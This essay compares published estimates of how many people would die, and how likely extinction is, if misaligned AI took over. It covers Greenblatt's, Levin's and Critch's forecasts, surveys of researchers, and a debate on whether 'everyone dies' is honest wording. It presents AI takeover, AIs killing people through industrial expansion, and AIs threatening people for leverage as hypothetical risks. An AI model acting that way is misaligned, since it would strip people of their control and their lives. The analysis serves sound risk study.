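The most detailed published estimate is in Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research. If misaligned AIs take over, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of the people now alive to die. The second figure is an average over all the ways a takeover could go, from almost no one dying to everyone dying.

Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion. Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, which could be enough because it would take so few of their resources. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive fails anyway, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing each other. That leaves

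0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and works. He makes two adjustments. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs have a large motive, which would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

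He doesn't explain how he splits the 25%. The 15% may come from his estimate of a 15% chance that AIs have no motive to spare people, since he thinks such AIs would kill everyone.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of humanity dies | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

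If the three causes are independent, the chance that none of them kills everyone is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. The chance of extinction is then about 22%, which Greenblatt gives as roughly 25%.

For expected deaths, he adds the 25% chance of extinction to the deaths in the other 75% of cases, where he thinks about 35% of people die:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

The 35% is also consistent with his other figures. If humanity avoids extinction, they imply that expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover about 21%, and AIs that want people dead perhaps 3%. Combining these without counting any death twice gives about 36%.

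The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the first guess of 85%. A commenter who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little at 10 to 15% at most. Putting 12% into the same formula gives about a 90% chance that expansion kills most people, and probably everyone. There is no experimental evidence yet on which guess is better.

The figure that comes closest to side-effect extinction is the 15%, since most of the other extinctions in the estimate involve killing on purpose.

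### What he thought in 2023

Greenblatt gave a rougher estimate two years earlier, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He put a 50% chance on AIs killing more than 99% of people after a takeover, and thought they would kill everyone in two-thirds of those cases, which made extinction 33% likely. When a reader asked why his figure was so high given his own arguments for survival, he said he was now nearer a third for the 99% threshold. An edit to his original comment lowers that figure again, to 20%, and puts a 40% chance on more than half of humanity dying.

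His estimate of the chance of extinction therefore started at a third, dropped to less than a fifth and rose to a quarter by 2025. Part of the rise might come from a change of definition. In 2023 he didn't count it as killing if AIs let everybody live a normal lifespan but ended human civilisation after that. The 2025 definition, which looks 300 years ahead, counts the same outcome as extinction unless people chose it.

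### Levin's and Critch's forecasts

John-Clark Levin's 2026 forecast covers all outcomes of superintelligence and is based on his argument that the middle ground is narrow. He gives 63% to outcomes where it kills under 1% of people, 8% to outcomes where it kills between 1% and 99%, and 29% to extinction or a tiny fraction of humanity surviving in zoo-like conditions. If there is a takeover, he expects it to kill 89% of people.

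Levin doesn't state his probability of a takeover, but one can work it out. Suppose that every takeover kills at least 1% of people and that nothing else in his forecast does. The chance of a takeover is then 29% + 8% = 37%. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, expected deaths per takeover are

(0.29 × 100% + 0.08 × 50%) ÷ 0.37 = 89%

which matches his figure. It also shows that he leaves almost no room for a takeover that kills hardly anyone, which Greenblatt considers possible. If one takeover in five were nearly bloodless, the same forecast would imply a 46% chance of takeover and expected deaths of 71%.

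By Levin's numbers, 78% of takeovers end in his worst group of outcomes, while Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Levin's group includes outcomes where people are kept alive in zoo-like conditions.

Of these forecasts, only Andrew Critch's gives an explicit estimate for gradual loss of control. In 2024 he put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 85%. Of that, 35 points come from people losing control of one of the first AI systems able to do all human work. The other 50 come from humanity getting through that stage, then gradually handing the Earth to AI and dying of pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a mixture. His forecast gives humanity a 65% chance of getting through the first stage, so it implies that the gradual process kills everyone in 77% of those cases. He expected the handover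 to happen mostly between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

Short public statements usually give a probability of extinction without stating a condition. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with staff and former staff of the large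 AI companies, gives Geoffrey Irving's estimate as about half and Neel Nanda's as 10% or more. Nate Soares gave a much higher figure in *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), but that figure is conditional on current trends continuing.

| Forecaster | Date | Condition | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | None | Irreversible damage to humanity's future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
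| Christiano | 2023 | None | Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | Billions of deaths | About 50% |
| Greenblatt | 2023 | AI takeover | AIs kill over 99% of people | 50%, later 20% |
| Greenblatt | 2023 | AI takeover | AIs kill everyone | 33% before his revision |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | AI takeover | Everyone dead within 300 years because of it | 25% |
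| Greenblatt | 2025 | AI takeover | Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| Critch | 2024 | None | Extinction by 2050 | 85% |
| Critch | 2024 | None | Extinction through gradual loss of control (part of the 85%) | 50% |
| Soares | 2025 | Current trends continue | Extinction | At least 95% |
| Levin | 2026 | None | Extinction, or a tiny fraction left in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Levin | 2026 | None | Between 1% and 99% of people killed | 8% |
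| Hubinger | 2026 | None | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton | 2026 | None | AI kills all humans within a decade | About 10% |
| Irving | 2026 | None | Extinction | About 50% |
| Nanda | 2026 | None | Extinction | At least 10% |

### Do these figures fit a production web?

Greenblatt's figures are conditional on a takeover, which he defines to exclude AIs gaining power through honest trade, as the companies do in the slow version of Critch's story. The figures therefore don't apply directly to a production web, though some of his reasoning does.

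Greenblatt's account of industrial expansion applies whether the factories' owners seized the land or bought it. In both cases, factories that fill the planet kill people, and survival depends on somebody powerful having a motive to prevent those deaths.

The deaths from the takeover itself don't apply to an indifferent AI economy, because nobody has to defeat humanity in a coup. If expansion were the only cause of death, Greenblatt's expected deaths would be about 30% instead of 50%. Wars between AI-run firms might kill as many people as a coup would, but he doesn't estimate that case separately.

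His 20% chance that a small motive fails would probably be too low for a production web. He gives an uncoordinated race as only one of several reasons for failure, but a production web is a race from the start. If the chance of failure were 50%, the basic formula would give a 57% chance of mass death from expansion instead of 32%. The chance of extinction might not rise as much, because even a racing firm could spare the resources for a small reservation.

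Critch's 50 percentage points apply directly to a competitive economy, but besides extinction as a side effect, they include armed conflict, in which AIs might kill people deliberately. They also leave out cases where people lose control early and industry then kills them, because Critch counts those in the other 35 points.

Critch's forecast also requires extinction to happen quickly. Binder estimates that an industrial explosion starting in 2030 would reach 1,000 times today's energy use in about 2044 if most doublings took a year, and in 2052 if they took two. For waste heat to kill the last people by 2050, growth would have to start early, run near the faster pace and rely on something other than solar panels on the ground. His forecast includes no explanation of how people in the remotest places would die in time. His scenarios better support an 85% chance of losing control for good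 by 2050 than an 85% chance that nobody is left.

### What the surveys ask

The best-known survey figures combine extinction with disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

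Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how newspapers reported a survey's result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But a researcher who answered 5% might have meant 4% for disempowerment and 1% for extinction, or the reverse, and nobody can separate the two from the answer.

AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. About a tenth of the 19,874 people invited took part. The survey's designers think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the places the sample was drawn from.

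A 2023 result suggests that respondents don't follow the wording very closely. Grace and colleagues asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from human inability to control AI. This event is narrower, so it can't be more likely, but the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Deleting "disempowerment" from the question might change the answers by much more or much less than it should.

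In its surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asks only about deaths. Its 2022 tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so a few thousand survivors would still have counted as extinction. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 0.38%. For AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, but it suggests that experts expected about a quarter of such catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters a little under a fifth.

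The latest round, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran in May and June 2026 and used the same 10% threshold. The median expert gives a 2% chance of the catastrophe by 2100 if AI has only become a capable assistant by 2030, and a 10% chance if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Survey and group | Date asked | Event | Median |
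|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2022 | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2022 | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
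| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | One AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% |

The two 10% medians in the table refer to very different events. A peaceful takeover that left eight billion people comfortable and powerless would count under AI Impacts' definition but not under the Forecasting Research Institute's. If a pandemic made with AI killed a billion people and humanity then recovered, it would count only under the institute's definition.

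A low enough threshold makes almost any risk look probable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to lead to outcomes such as a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or $100 billion in losses within five years if nothing much changed.

The probability can depend more on who is asked than on the definition. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, two and a half times the AI researchers' figure for a similar outcome. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before anyone had spoken.

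Estimates from language models don't settle the matter either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the AI Impacts question from 241 language models built by 33 developers. The median was 10%, and 90% of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' close agreement probably reflects overlapping training data, in which figures like 5% and 10% appear often, so their estimates shouldn't count as 241 separate opinions.

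### From a takeover figure to an extinction figure

Comparing these numbers requires converting them. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20%, close to Christiano's 22%, Greenblatt's 2025 figures give the following.

| Outcome | Share of takeovers | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 100% | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe through takeover | Up to 100% | Up to 20% |
| Extinction from any cause after takeover | 25% | 5% |
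| Side-effect extinction after takeover | 15% | 3% |

The same person can therefore say "5%" or "20%" without changing his mind. The 20% is an upper limit on the chance of existential catastrophe, because some takeovers might not waste most of what humanity could have achieved. For example, AIs might build a good civilisation of their own or give people a large share of the future. If a quarter of takeovers turned out that way, the chance of existential catastrophe would be 15%.

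Expected deaths are 10% of humanity (50% of 20%), or about 800 million people. That is twice the expected deaths from the 5% chance of extinction alone, because people also die in takeovers that leave survivors.

Inferring the chance of takeover from the chance of extinction is less reliable. If Hubinger's 10% for extinction came entirely from takeovers, the chance of takeover would be 40% by Greenblatt's ratio but only 13% by Levin's. Two people who agree on the risk of extinction could therefore disagree by a factor of three about the risk of takeover. Some extinctions might also involve no takeover, for instance if a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen or if a production web had gained its power through honest trade.

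### Does a moderate difference change what anyone should do?

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical worldviews, people should act in much the same way whether a takeover would kill 25% of humanity or 90%, and whether it would lead to extinction 10% of the time or 90%. Levin agrees, though his own figures are far higher. Christiano also considers the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and he cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation as well as surviving.

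This is clearly right for anyone deciding whether to worry about AI takeover at all, but less clearly right for people who have to weigh that risk against something else.

Suppose someone cares only about people now alive and is deciding whether to delay AI by a year. About 60 million people die every year. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would have saved them all, the delay has to prevent 60 million deaths to be worthwhile. If a takeover would kill 89% of people, the delay has to lower the chance of a takeover by 0.8 percentage points. If a takeover would kill only 25%, the delay has to lower that chance by 3 points. A government that reasoned this way and thought a year's delay would lower the chance by 1.5 points would support the delay in the first case and oppose it in the second.

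For people alive today, expected deaths matter much more than whether anyone survives. A catastrophe that kills 99.9% of humanity gives each person almost the same chance of dying as one that kills everybody.

If AIs keep nearly all the reachable galaxies, humanity loses nearly all of its potential long-term future, whether it dies out or lives on around one star. Soares says in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that he hasn't thought much about whether people might get a spare asteroid or an alien zoo, because it hardly matters compared with the rest of the universe. Someone with his priorities would focus on reducing the 20% in the example and care little about how it divides between death and disempowerment.

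In 2023 Greenblatt raised a possibility that would reverse this. If AIs made far-reaching trades with distant civilisations, the universe might look much the same whether humans or AIs controlled it. The main loss would then be what happened to people during the transition, and anyone who cared about them should worry about that. He called this plausible rather than likely. It depends on the same speculative trades as the hope that AIs might spare people for a reward.

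### Are refuges or bargains worth funding?

Here the line between extinction and survival matters more. Suppose a shelter for 10,000 people would keep them alive in one in twenty cases where industry would otherwise kill everyone. With the 3% from the example, the shelter would prevent extinction 0.15% of the time and save 15 lives on average. Lowering the chance of takeover by a tenth of a percentage point would save four million lives on average.

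A case for shelters must therefore rest on the value of keeping the species going. That value would be much greater after a failed takeover attempt than after a successful one, because the survivors would get the planet back. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed attempts without preventing a takeover in the long run. Shelters designed for pandemics may be a better investment than ones designed to outlast an AI economy.

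Bargains do better by the same arithmetic. Assuming a 20% chance of takeover and a population of eight billion, if promising AIs a reward made them one percentage point more likely to spare humanity after a takeover, it would save up to 16 million lives on average. Lowering the chance of takeover by one point would save about 40 million and also protect the long-term future. So bargains are worth some money if they are cheap, and promising AIs planets that nobody owns yet would cost very little.

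One commenter on Soares's post objects that relying on helpful aliens is giving up, because nothing people do now makes much difference to whether it works. The objection applies to aliens but not to promises that people make themselves. Another danger, which Greenblatt mentions, is that an AI might threaten to harm people to extract something from whoever cares about them. Greenblatt expects this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. Making human lives valuable to AIs could therefore also encourage such threats.

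### Is it honest to say that everyone dies?

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carl Shulman had already objected to this kind of statement in 2023, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*.

Shulman argues that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If AIs would probably leave people alive with a small share of resources, then telling the public that death is almost certain could frighten them into action on false grounds. He thinks Soares should be especially careful because Soares mostly wants to save the long-term future, and talk of certain death is a convenient way to persuade people who don't share that priority. Shulman says that climate activists, similarly, shouldn't claim that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone.

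Soares denies that he is misleading anyone. He admits that his argument about a truly indifferent AI doesn't by itself show that everyone will probably die, but he believes that they will. He sees no plausible way for humanity to continue after such a takeover without going through something he would plainly call death. Aliens might later restore people from stored brain scans, he says, but most people who believe in an afterlife still warn each other about lethal dangers without mentioning it. He agrees that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he means that people will be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he considers that outcome unlikely. He also doubts that most people, on reflection, would care mainly about themselves and their loved ones.

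Shulman accepted that Soares was sincere and said that, in that case, he objected to the claim itself. He added that people could keep a small share of resources without being confined to the solar system or to primitive technology, since AIs could avoid both limits using few resources.

People who sincerely believe that "everyone dies" aren't lying when they say it, but listeners also need to know how contested the claim is. Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and even Levin, who is much more pessimistic, expects an average of 11% of people to survive one. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can honestly warn that "AI could kill everyone", but anyone who says "everyone dies" is asking the public to accept one side of an unsettled dispute.

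The vaguer wording can also confuse readers. One reader of the exchange had assumed that nearly all researchers thought unaligned AI would kill everybody, and was unsure whether "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for these estimates, meant the chance of unaligned AI, of everyone dying or of bad outcomes in general. Greenblatt hoped that the question of whether a takeover would kill everybody wouldn't be a sticking point for anyone, because a takeover would be terrible either way.

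News reports blur the same distinctions. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which isn't the same as extinction. The Los Angeles Times article gives Hubinger's figure correctly, but its summary changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which could shorten the period from ten years to about four. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* claims that Hinton shares Soares's view because both signed a statement calling extinction from AI a global priority. That statement contains no probability, and Hinton's own figure is about 10%.
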